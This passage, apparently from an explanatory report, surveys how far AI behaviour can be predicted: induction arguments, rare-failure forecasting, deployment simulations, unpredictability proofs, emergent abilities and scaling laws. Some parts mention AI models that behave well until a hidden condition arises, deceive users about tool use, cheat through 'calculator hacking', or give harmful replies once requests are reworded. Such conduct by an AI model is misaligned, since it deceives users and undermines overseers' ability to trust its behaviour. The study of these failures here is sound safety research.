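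A failure doesn't prove that an ability is missing, either, since a system may be able to draw a distinction and not use it. Anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks some ability must assume that the model used what ability it had. Evaluators already knew that tests give only lower bounds on ability, and they usually explained this by saying that a better prompt might have got a better result. Under Mahran's theory, better prompts cannot raise the minimum that a given evaluator can certify, but replacing the evaluator with one that draws finer distinctions can. A second evaluator helps only if it distinguishes something that the first one doesn't.

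These theorems don't rely on unproven conjectures, but they assume that a system keeps no memory between tests. They also concern only whether a system can tell inputs apart, which is much less than being able to do a task. A system that can copy its prompt word for word counts as telling all prompts apart, even if it understands none of them. Language models can do this with most short prompts, so we can learn little about their competence from the certified minimum.

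### Arvan's argument from endlessly many functions

The philosopher Marcus Arvan claimed in 2024, in the journal *AI & Society*, to have proved that nobody can reliably interpret language models or align them with human values. He argues that infinitely many functions fit any finite set of observations. A model that has been helpful in every test may have learned to be helpful always, or to be helpful until some condition arises and harmful after that. The condition could be anything, so there are infinitely many functions of the second kind. Arvan concludes that misalignment is always much more probable than alignment, however much evidence people collect. He thinks looking inside the network doesn't help, because researchers make only finitely many observations there too.

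The premise is true, and it is the ordinary problem of induction. Nelson Goodman's famous 1955 version uses the invented word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green". The same reasoning would undermine confidence in bridges and medicines. It would also undermine Arvan's own proposal to control AI as societies control people, by deterring and correcting bad behaviour, because expecting deterrence to work next year also means generalising from finitely many past cases.

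The argument wrongly infers "more probable" from "more functions". Counting functions gives probabilities only if all of them are equally likely, and infinitely many functions cannot all have the same positive probability, because the total would exceed 1. Someone can consistently give "always helpful" a probability of 0.9 and divide the remaining 0.1 among infinitely many other functions.

Even when the number of possible functions is finite, counting those that fit the test results is a poor guide to how a network will behave on untested inputs. Suppose the bank has tested its loan network on half of the $2^{30}$ possible sets of answers. There are $2^{536{,}870{,}912}$ functions that fit the results. If they were all equally likely, the network's decision on each untested applicant would be a coin toss. But a network with 10,000 weights of 32 bits each can compute at most $2^{320{,}000}$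 different functions, so it could have learned only a minute fraction of these. Training also makes some of the remaining functions much more likely than others, which is why trained networks do far better than chance on new examples.

We can make useful predictions without knowing which function a model has learned, because the 3/n rule holds whichever it is, as long as future inputs come from the same source as the tests. The bank could also test the other half of the inputs, leaving nothing to infer. The network has no clock, so with fixed weights it can't start behaving differently on a certain date unless its input reveals the date.

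Arvan could reply that nobody can test a language model on every input, and that people have much less experience with such systems than with emeralds. Both points are fair, but they concern the strength of the evidence, and better evidence could answer them. The argument does establish that finite observations of behaviour never give certainty about untested conditions. Bellot and colleagues prove a similar result, and also give the exact conditions under which an observer can still rule something out.

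### Forecasting from the riskiest test queries

A test that records only passes and failures leaves out how likely the model was to fail. When a model refuses a harmful request, the chance that it would have complied might have been one in ten or one in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast failures that have not happened yet.

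For each query in a small test set, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. They then extrapolate the highest of these probabilities to a larger number of queries. If $Q(n)$ is the level that only one query in $n$ exceeds, they assume that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

and choose $C$ and $k$ to fit the ten riskiest test queries. Suppose, for instance, that the riskiest query in ten has an elicitation probability of $10^{-8}$ and the riskiest in 100 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is $10^{-2}$ for 1,000 queries, 10% for 10,000 and 32% for 100,000. A developer could therefore foresee a serious problem although no test query had more than a one in 10,000 chance of causing it.

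The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The theory allows three types of tail. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, and whether that type fits a given model is an empirical question.

The researchers tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for information about dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast how risky the worst of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, with as few as 100 test queries, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the riskiest ones. Most of these experiments forecast the probability of one exact harmful sentence, because that is easy to compute. A smaller experiment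 counted any reply that contained a key word, and its forecasts were also fairly accurate.

Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000 and drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source. Their method therefore addresses the limit that comes from running few tests, but not the one that comes from untested conditions.

### Estimating rare outputs from a model's internals

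Someone with white-box access to a model can estimate probabilities that are too small for ordinary testing to measure. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares methods for doing this, using transformers with one, two and four layers and eight sources of random text, such as strings of Spanish words. Each method had to estimate how often a model would rank a particular token as the most probable next one. The tokens' true frequencies were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which Wu and Hilton measured by running each model about 4.3 billion times. Each method was limited to 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would usually have found no instance of the token.

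One type of method, importance sampling, uses the model's gradients to find inputs that make the rare token more likely. It samples these inputs more often, then gives each one less weight to correct for this. If an input is 1,000 times as common in the new sample as in the original source, it counts for a thousandth as much.

The other type extrapolates from the model's internal activity. The better of two such methods records the activity just before the output step for many random inputs and splits each record into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Finally, it counts how many would produce the token. The method assumes the two parts vary independently, which may be false.

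Both types of method beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But it has to find an input that triggers the behaviour, which is sometimes infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled summary of its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen hash, but we can easily estimate the hash's probability by treating the outputs as random.

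Parulekar and Liu (2026) later studied the same models in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and ranked the methods differently. They found that importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest tokens as exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. The extrapolation method never estimated zero, but it overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

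Parulekar and Liu proposed a third method, called splitting, which reaches a rare event in stages. An event with a probability of one in 10,000 can be broken into four steps that each have a probability of one in ten, and each step is easy to measure. Their version was less biased than the extrapolation method, but its errors varied more from token to token. Which method is better depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If underestimating a danger is much worse than a false alarm, the method that overestimates is preferable.

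These experiments involve tiny models and single tokens. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied importance sampling to full replies from models with up to about 14 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests at temperature zero. With 10,000 randomly sampled replies per request, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful reply.

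One method reduces the number of samples needed to estimate how often a model gives harmful replies. It alters the model's internal activity to make harmful replies common, then reweights the replies to recover the original model's probabilities. It needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing, and 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The method requires the model's weights and relies on a second model to judge which replies are harmful.

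Angell and colleagues also had another model reword the requests, without trying to trick the target model. Rewording one request to Llama-3.1-8B raised the chance of a harmful reply from about one in eight million to 28%. Safe replies to one wording are therefore weak evidence that other wordings are safe. Predictions based on many wordings were better. Estimates from 30% of the reworded requests predicted the highest risk among the other 70% well.

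Some methods work without access to a model's internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses splitting to estimate how often a prompt makes a model write excessively long responses. The researchers tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 evaluations. But they used a formula to generate the prompts from random numbers, and they warn that the probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

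### Replaying real conversations

The best way to make tests representative is to draw them from actual use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They removed the last reply from conversations with an older model and had the new model write a replacement. An automatic grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their forecasts before looking at the rates of misbehaviour after release.

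Across three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. Overall, they were no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, partly because many rates hardly changed.

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned a form of cheating that OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real service, such as how tools behaved. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the simulation had matched the service perfectly.

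This suggests that much of the error comes from current methods. But the 3/n rule still applies, so 100,000 clean conversations cannot rule out a behaviour that occurs in 0.003% of conversations. A more accurate simulation would not remove grading errors either. The same grader labelled the simulated and the real conversations, so any misbehaviour it cannot detect would be missing from both counts.

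## Predicting a system more capable than its predictor

The usual argument that people cannot predict a system more intelligent than themselves, however thoroughly they test it, proves much less than it appears to. There is a sound proof for systems that learn what someone has predicted about them, but it applies equally to very simple machines.

### A proof by contradiction

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, defines unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently predict" which actions an intelligent system will take to reach its goals, even if they know the goals. The proof has four steps:

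1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person can make the same decisions, by doing whatever they predict the superintelligence would do.
3. The person is therefore as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, which is a contradiction.

The third step fails if the prediction comes from a copy of the system. Someone who has the weights can run them on the same input, with the same random numbers, and read off the decision. This takes as much computing as the system itself uses, but the person doesn't need to understand how the system decides. If we count the person and the copy together as being as intelligent as the system, the proof applies only to people working unaided. According to *Vinge's Principle*, an article in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, anyone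 who writes a superhuman chess program gives up the ability to predict its exact moves "without machine aid".

The proof also rules out only perfect prediction. It shows that an unaided person must get at least one decision wrong, but not how many. A superintelligence asked for 7 × 8 will presumably answer 56, and a child can learn the best moves in tic-tac-toe. Someone could predict 99% of a chess program's moves without contradicting the proof, because they could still be a much weaker player. Over a game of 40 moves, they would have about a one in three chance of getting at least one wrong, and one bad move can lose a game. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance.

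With these qualifications, the argument is valid and does not depend on any unproved conjecture, but it does little more than restate a definition. If a system makes better decisions than any unaided person could, no unaided person can work out all its decisions in advance.

Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability means AI can never be 100% safe. This does not follow, because people can guarantee that an action will have some property without knowing which action it will be. If a small program blocks illegal moves, we can be sure that a chess program's next move will be legal, even if we cannot predict the move. Similarly, a reliable proof checker guarantees that any proof it accepts is valid, even if nobody could have foreseen the proof. Safety is harder to guarantee because nobody has defined it as precisely as the rules of chess define a legal move.

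### Unknown moves and a known winner

The idea behind the proof is older and comes from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his account of trying to write a story similar to one about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." To work out what such a character would think of, an author would already have to be that intelligent.

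Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, accepts this point about a more intelligent agent's actions but argues that we can still know something about the agent. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he imagines a game between Garry Kasparov, a former world chess champion, and a weaker grandmaster. For either player, Yudkowsky's best guess at the next move would be whichever move looked best to him, yet he would expect Kasparov to win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport may be unable to predict a single turn but can be confident of arriving.

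A thought experiment on Arbital shows that such confidence can't be derived from our guesses about individual moves alone. Suppose you play against Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997, and before each of its turns you assign a probability to every possible move. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. Your forecast for the next move is then the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a mistake. With unlimited computing power, you could trace every line of play and would not need a separate belief about Deep Blue's strength.

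Chess ratings turn this kind of belief into numbers. FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*, from the international chess federation, gives a formula that closely matches its official tables:

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

Here $D$ is a player's rating advantage and $E$ is the expected score per game, where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For an advantage of 400 points, $E = 1/(1 + 0.1) \approx 0.91$. The stronger player should score about 91 points in 100 games, perhaps from 91 wins and nine losses, or from 82 wins and 18 draws. For an advantage of 800 points, the expected score is 0.99, so the result becomes easier to predict as the difference grows. Yampolskiy's suggested rule of thumb, that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence, may still be true of the moves.

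Someone who only records results could make these predictions without understanding the play. If player B is rated 400 points above A, and C is rated 400 points above B, the formula gives C an expected score about 100 times A's in a match between them, even if the two have never met.

The formula is a statistical model, though, so its accuracy has to be tested against real games. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* reports that in 836 games where the players' ratings differed by exactly 400 points, the higher-rated players scored 88.2%, slightly less than the formula predicts.

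### Knowing the goal and the competence

Yudkowsky notes that the passenger can predict arriving at the airport only if they know that the friend driving wants to get them there, can plan well enough to do it, and knows the city. The corresponding facts are easy to establish in chess. Programmers build the goal of winning into a chess program, ratings measure its competence, and the board is its whole environment.

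All of this is less certain for a general AI system. Yampolskiy points out that people may know a system's goal only in abstract terms, such as "make the world better". Even a precise training objective is not enough to identify the system's goal, because systems with different goals may behave identically during training. Competence is also hard to measure when a system is superhuman at some tasks and poor at others.

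A system's greater competence does not help us predict the outcome if we are wrong about its goal. If a friend is secretly driving to the railway station instead of the airport, better driving makes it more certain that the passenger will miss the flight. Suppose we are 80% sure of a system's goal, the system achieves its goal 99% of the time, and any other goal it might have would prevent the result we expect. Our prediction then has about a 79% chance of being right, and perfect competence would raise this only to 80%.

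We can also predict that a system will reach its goal without knowing how it will get there or whether it will cause harm along the way. The friend may reach the airport by driving dangerously, and Yampolskiy argues that most ways of reaching any desirable state of the world are unsafe.

Some predictions don't require knowing a system's goal. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine full of superconducting cables. We could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for, because energy is useful for almost any purpose. Yampolskiy also reviews objections from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that if several superintelligent systems competed, economics would help predict their behaviour, and the physicist Michael Nielsen, who argued that the laws of physics would still exclude some outcomes. These are reasonable objections to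 the claim that nothing is predictable, but many harmful outcomes are consistent with both physics and economics.

A system is also easier to predict when it can take only a limited set of actions. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observes that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. This prediction depends on what the program is connected to rather than how intelligent it is. Such predictions are much less reassuring for an agent that can run code and send messages.

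### A machine that does the opposite

Consider a program that reads a 0 or a 1 and prints the other digit. Someone has to predict what it will print and must give it the prediction as its input. Let $P$ be the prediction and $A$ the program's output. The program ensures that $A = 1 - P$, while a correct prediction requires $P = A$. Together these give

$$P = 1 - P,$$

which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies. The prediction is therefore wrong, whatever the predictor knows and however fast it can calculate.

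It is an unconditional theorem that no predictor can give a correct yes-or-no forecast of an AI system's behaviour if the system reads the forecast and always does the opposite. The program used in the proof resembles the one in the halting problem that does the opposite of what a halting-checker predicts, but it doesn't have to run the predictor because it is given the forecast. The program is also trivially simple, so a system can be unpredictable in this way without being more capable than its predictor. The theorem does not apply to systems that ignore such forecasts or conform to them.

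In an early attempt at this kind of result, the philosopher Karl Popper gave three arguments in 1950 that a physical predictor cannot fully predict its own future. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, find them unconvincing. Two of the arguments depend on the limit to how much a finite predictor can record about itself. In the third, Popper uses Gödel's theorem to construct a mathematical question and argues that a computer cannot predict whether it will be able to answer that question. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a better-designed computer could respond to every mathematical question with an error message, which would be easy to predict.

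Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, called a person "contrapredictive" if their main aim is to prove predictions about them wrong. Scriven wanted to show that such a person can defeat even a secret prediction. If they have the same information as the predictor and enough computing power, they can work out the prediction and then do something else. Scriven noted that a computer could be programmed to do the same.

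Scriven wanted to conclude that one subject could defeat all predictors, but Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found a hidden premise in his argument. The predictor has to work out what the subject will do while the subject works out what the predictor will conclude, and the more one calculates, the more the other must. Scriven assumed that both could have enough computing power to finish, which Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe. Without that premise, every predictor will fail against some possible subject, but every subject is predictable by some possible predictor.

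Rummens and Cuypers avoid this difficulty by requiring the predictor to reveal the prediction at a fixed time before the subject acts. The subject then has nothing to work out, and the proof above applies.

### Keeping the forecast from the system

A predictor can avoid this problem by not telling the system its prediction. If an onlooker knows that an announcer will give the contrary program a 0, the onlooker can write "1" in a sealed envelope and be right. The program's behaviour is completely determined, but, as Rummens and Cuypers explain, the announced prediction fails because it is one of the causes of that behaviour, whereas the sealed one has no effect on it.

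For a language model with fixed weights, the predictor can test whether a prediction must be kept secret from the model to come true. At temperature zero, they can tell one copy that it will answer yes and another that it will answer no. If either copy answers as predicted, they can safely announce that prediction to the real system. If neither does, they can run a third copy without announcing a prediction and keep its answer secret.

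Keeping a forecast secret works less well against a system that can work it out. By Lewis and Richardson's reasoning, success then depends on which side can calculate enough, and a system more capable than its predictor may have the advantage. Scriven also points out that a subject who cannot work out the forecast can choose at random, which limits the predictor's chance of being right to $1/n$ when there are $n$ options.

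### Announcing a forecast that comes true

The other way out is to predict a quantity that can vary continuously, such as a percentage. Scriven thought that a contrary subject could defeat these forecasts too. If the forecast is that the subject will choose some option $r$% of the time, they can choose it $(100-r)$% of the time. But a forecast of 50% would be correct, because a subject following this rule would also choose the option 50% of the time.

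In 1954 two economics papers showed that such exceptions are common. One was by Herbert Simon, about election forecasts, and the other, more general one was by Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*. Let $R(p)$ be what happens when a forecaster announces $p$. A correct announcement is a solution of

$$p = R(p),$$

which is known as a fixed point. At least one exists if the quantity has a lower and an upper limit and $R$ is continuous, meaning that the outcome never jumps as the announcement changes. If the forecaster announces the lowest possible value, the outcome cannot be below the forecast. If they announce the highest, it cannot be above. Somewhere in between, the difference between outcome and forecast must pass through zero. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to forecasts of several quantities at once.

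Suppose a regulator announces what share of companies will comply with a new AI safety rule, and companies make less effort to comply if they expect others to. If the regulator announces a share $p$, the actual share is $0.9 - 0.5p$. Announcing 90% would lead to 45% compliance, and announcing 45% would lead to 67.5%, so both forecasts would be wrong. The forecast is correct when the announced and actual shares are equal. Solving $p = 0.9 - 0.5p$ gives $p = 0.6$, so if the regulator announces 60%, 60% of companies comply.

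Palacio-Vera (2023) objects in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that forecasters can calculate this number only if they know how people will react, including how far they will believe the forecast. There may therefore be a correct announcement that no one can find. But in the compliance example, the regulator could find it by trial and error. If each year's forecast is the previous year's result, the forecasts are 90%, 45%, 67.5%, 56.25% and so on, and the distance from 60% halves every time. This works because compliance changes by only half as much as the forecast. If it changed by more than the forecast, the errors would grow.

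The theorem can fail if the reaction to a forecast changes abruptly at some value. Scriven gives the example of voters who abandon a candidate as soon as a forecast shows that candidate winning. Suppose a candidate has 55% support, but 10% of all voters would switch from that candidate to the opponent if the forecast were above 50%. Any forecast above 50% then leads to a result of 45%, and any other forecast leads to 55%, so no announced percentage can be right.

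Harel (2026) argues in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* that continuity often fails in real life. With ten voters, for example, a candidate's share can take only 11 values. This is a valid objection to applying the theorem literally, but it matters little in a large election. If the result changes gradually with the forecast, some announcement will still be correct to within about one vote. Jumps like the one in Scriven's example are a more serious problem. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that even in well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

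Grunberg and Modigliani conceded that no public forecast can be correct if people are determined to falsify it. According to Harel, they compared this to a game of matching coins in which one player has to show their coin first. They thought such cases were unimportant in practice, but Harel suggests that companies under price controls may produce less than officials forecast, to discredit the officials and get the controls lifted.

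Whether a probability announced to a contrary machine can be correct depends on how the machine reacts. If it reads a probability $p$ that it will print 1 and then prints 1 with probability $1-p$, announcing 50% is correct, though no more informative than a coin toss. If it always prints 1 when $p$ is below 50% and always prints 0 otherwise, its chance of printing 1 jumps from 100% to 0% at $p = 50\%$ and never equals $p$, so every announced probability is wrong.

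## Surprises in training and unrepeatable outputs

Language models sometimes surprise even their developers. A larger model may have an ability that smaller ones lacked, and one model may answer the same question differently each time. Researchers have already removed some of this unpredictability, so not all of it is inherent. Writers often treat it as inherent, though. For example, the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refers to the "inherent unpredictability" of new abilities.

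### Abilities that seem to come from nowhere

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and collects dozens of examples. OpenAI's GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero at adding and subtracting three-digit numbers, but the 13-billion-parameter model scored much higher. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump, but only at 68 billion.

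Experts sometimes misjudged what larger models would be able to do. Even with 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause and suggested changing them. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later did much better than chance without those changes. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody can predict emergent abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models.

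### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring creates most of these jumps. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its chance of earning the point is $p^{10}$:

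| Chance of getting each token right | Average number right out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.006 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |

The error per token halves from each row to the next. The second column rises smoothly, but the third stays near zero and then rises sharply. On a test of 100 questions, the weakest model would more likely than not score zero, so an observer might conclude that it had no ability. Someone who knew the first column could have forecast the last row from the ones above it.

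The independence assumption is false for real models, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the predictions they drew from it held up. When they rescored GPT-3 models' answers to arithmetic problems by roughly how many tokens were wrong, the jumps turned into gradual improvement. When they kept the strict scoring and added many more test problems, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the jumps others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model's top choice is correct.

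This is a good reply to the claim that the jumps are unpredictable, but the jumps still matter. A phone number with one wrong digit is useless, so for someone using the model, the ability still appears late and suddenly. Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They measured the probability models gave to the correct answers on six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it was already rising in models whose scores were near chance. They pointed out that they could not predict from this the model size at which scores would start to rise.

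### Jumps that survive the reply

Some jumps in performance remain under gradual scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of text and compared their test scores with their training loss. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction.

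On eight of the 12 tests Du and colleagues used, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, including the multiple-choice exam MMLU and the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, models of every size did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores began to rise. Du and colleagues also rescored MMLU and a similar Chinese exam by the probability given to the correct choice, a measure with no threshold, and scores still stayed flat before they began to rise.

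This regularity helps with prediction if the threshold is known, because a developer can forecast when the loss will cross it. But someone has to train a model past the threshold to find it. The figure of 2.2 is also specific to one mixture of text and one way of dividing it into tokens.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found another kind of jump in performance. Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in a random order, and researchers usually train only one model of each size. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers that differed only in these random choices. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed, with few in between. The two groups remained when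 the researchers replaced exact scoring with a continuous measure of error.

The share of successful models rose gradually as the models got wider. Someone who trained one model of each size might therefore see a sudden jump, a smooth rise or a fall, depending on luck. But success became possible abruptly. Models with a single layer never learned to add the longer numbers, however wide they were.

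Training hundreds of large models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues used Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has about half a billion parameters. For each mixture of data, they produced 80 models by resetting its final layers at random and training it further. When 5% of the data consisted of MMLU questions, most of the models failed even to answer in the required format. At 10% they split into two groups, and above 20% all 80 answered properly. When the experiment used a model three times the size, the results did not split into two groups at 10%.

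Given these results, a forecast near a threshold should be a probability of success, since two runs with the same budget can end differently. For a developer who can afford only one run, predicting the outcome may be like predicting one toss of the coin that lands heads 70% of the time, where even the best guess is often wrong. The evidence comes from small or partly reset models, and nobody knows how often training a frontier model involves this kind of luck.

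### Why loss is easier to forecast than skill

Developers can forecast training loss quite well. The usual formula is

$$L(p,d) = E + \frac{A}{p^{a}} + \frac{B}{d^{b}}$$

where $p$ is the number of parameters, $d$ is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to smaller training runs. $E$ is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became. The formula is an observed regularity and nobody has derived it from first principles, but curves of this kind have held across more than seven orders of magnitude of computation.

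Loss has two advantages over a test score. It averages over an enormous number of tokens, so an unexpected gain in one skill barely changes it. It also shows small improvements in weak models, whereas a test those models always fail gives no trend to extrapolate.

A forecast of a model's loss is of limited use for predicting whether the model will be able to write malware. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found only 18 (39%) on which scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest, scores jumped, fluctuated, got worse or showed no trend.

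Small details of a test can change the pattern of scores. On a set of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in one study, which offered fewer answer choices, and followed a clean curve in another. On a different test, one study's models showed no trend because their losses were too similar to reveal it. Some of the irregularity therefore comes from how people run the experiments. Lourie and colleagues say their conclusion holds "under current practice" and compare the situation to when neural networks were notoriously hard to train.

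Later work supports that comparison. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) investigated why forecasts from very small models had a bad reputation. The main reason was poorly chosen training settings, such as how far each step changes the weights. Small models are very sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The researchers saw no regular curve when they tried four combinations of settings at each size, but they got an accurate one with 256. They still warn that small errors compound in long extrapolations.

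### Forecasting a skill that small models lack

In some conditions, researchers can forecast test scores directly from the amount of computation. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted the formula

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where $Q$ is the score, adjusted for guessing, and $C$ is the computation used in training. Suppose the score is 25% and 100 times more computation raises it to 50%. That halves $-\ln Q$, so another factor of 100 should halve it again and give 71%. On 12 tests, the formula predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more computation, with an average error of about two percentage points. The error on GSM8K was larger, at 5.6 points.

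Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula only to models that scored at least five points better than chance, so it can't predict when an ability will first appear. In January 2026, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* still described predicting test scores reliably as a challenge.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get information from models that score almost zero. The researchers give the model a hint, such as a worked solution with some words hidden, and vary how much it reveals. Without hints, the models in one family scored almost nothing on GSM8K until their training used about $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations. With half the words of the solution visible, models trained with about a thousandth as many operations scored above 7%.

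More help had much the same effect as more training. If seeing half the solution helps as much as 100 times more training computation, a small model's score with that hint indicates how a model trained with 100 times the computation will score without it. The researchers fitted a single S-shaped curve to scores from models of many sizes with many levels of help, then used it to predict how a large model would score with no help.

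In their best example, they used a different kind of hint, in which a stronger model that could see the solution influenced the choice of each token. They used models trained with at most $10^{20}$ operations to predict the GSM8K score of a model trained with $10^{23}$. Their prediction was within three points of the true score, 25.9%, while the standard method missed by 13 points. Across several model families and three tests, hints reduced the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

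This is strong evidence that, at least on these tests, the flat line of zeros came from measurements that captured too little information. However, the large models already existed, so someone could have looked up the results being forecast. The method also needs a test, and usually a worked solution to every problem on it, so developers cannot use it to foresee an ability that nobody has thought to test. A forecast for a newly trained model also doesn't establish what people will later get it to do. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that further training often brings out latent abilities, so models that used similar amounts of computation can differ widely.

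### The record of AI forecasts

Forecasting the whole field is harder than forecasting one training run, because it also depends on how much companies will spend and what researchers will discover. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of such forecasts, including his own. Most had been too slow:

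| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
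| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. According to Todd, anyone who assumed that anything they promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

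Todd traces his errors to two main mistakes. The first was in how he read test scores. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. A score that starts at 2% and doubles every six months would reach 32% after two years, while someone who added two points every six months would expect 10%. The doubling has to stop eventually, since no score can exceed 100%. The second mistake was in choosing which trend to follow. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last. Todd often chose a figure halfway between the two trends, which was bound to be wrong whichever one continued.

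Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. This suggests that people can correct the bias, as does the fact that nearly all the errors were in the same direction. But most of the five rows in the table share a single cause, faster progress than expected, so they are not independent evidence. If progress slows, forecasters who have just learned to expect more may err the other way. Some of the uncertainty in early 2025 was also unavoidable given what anyone knew then, and forecasters could only have reflected it by giving a wider range.

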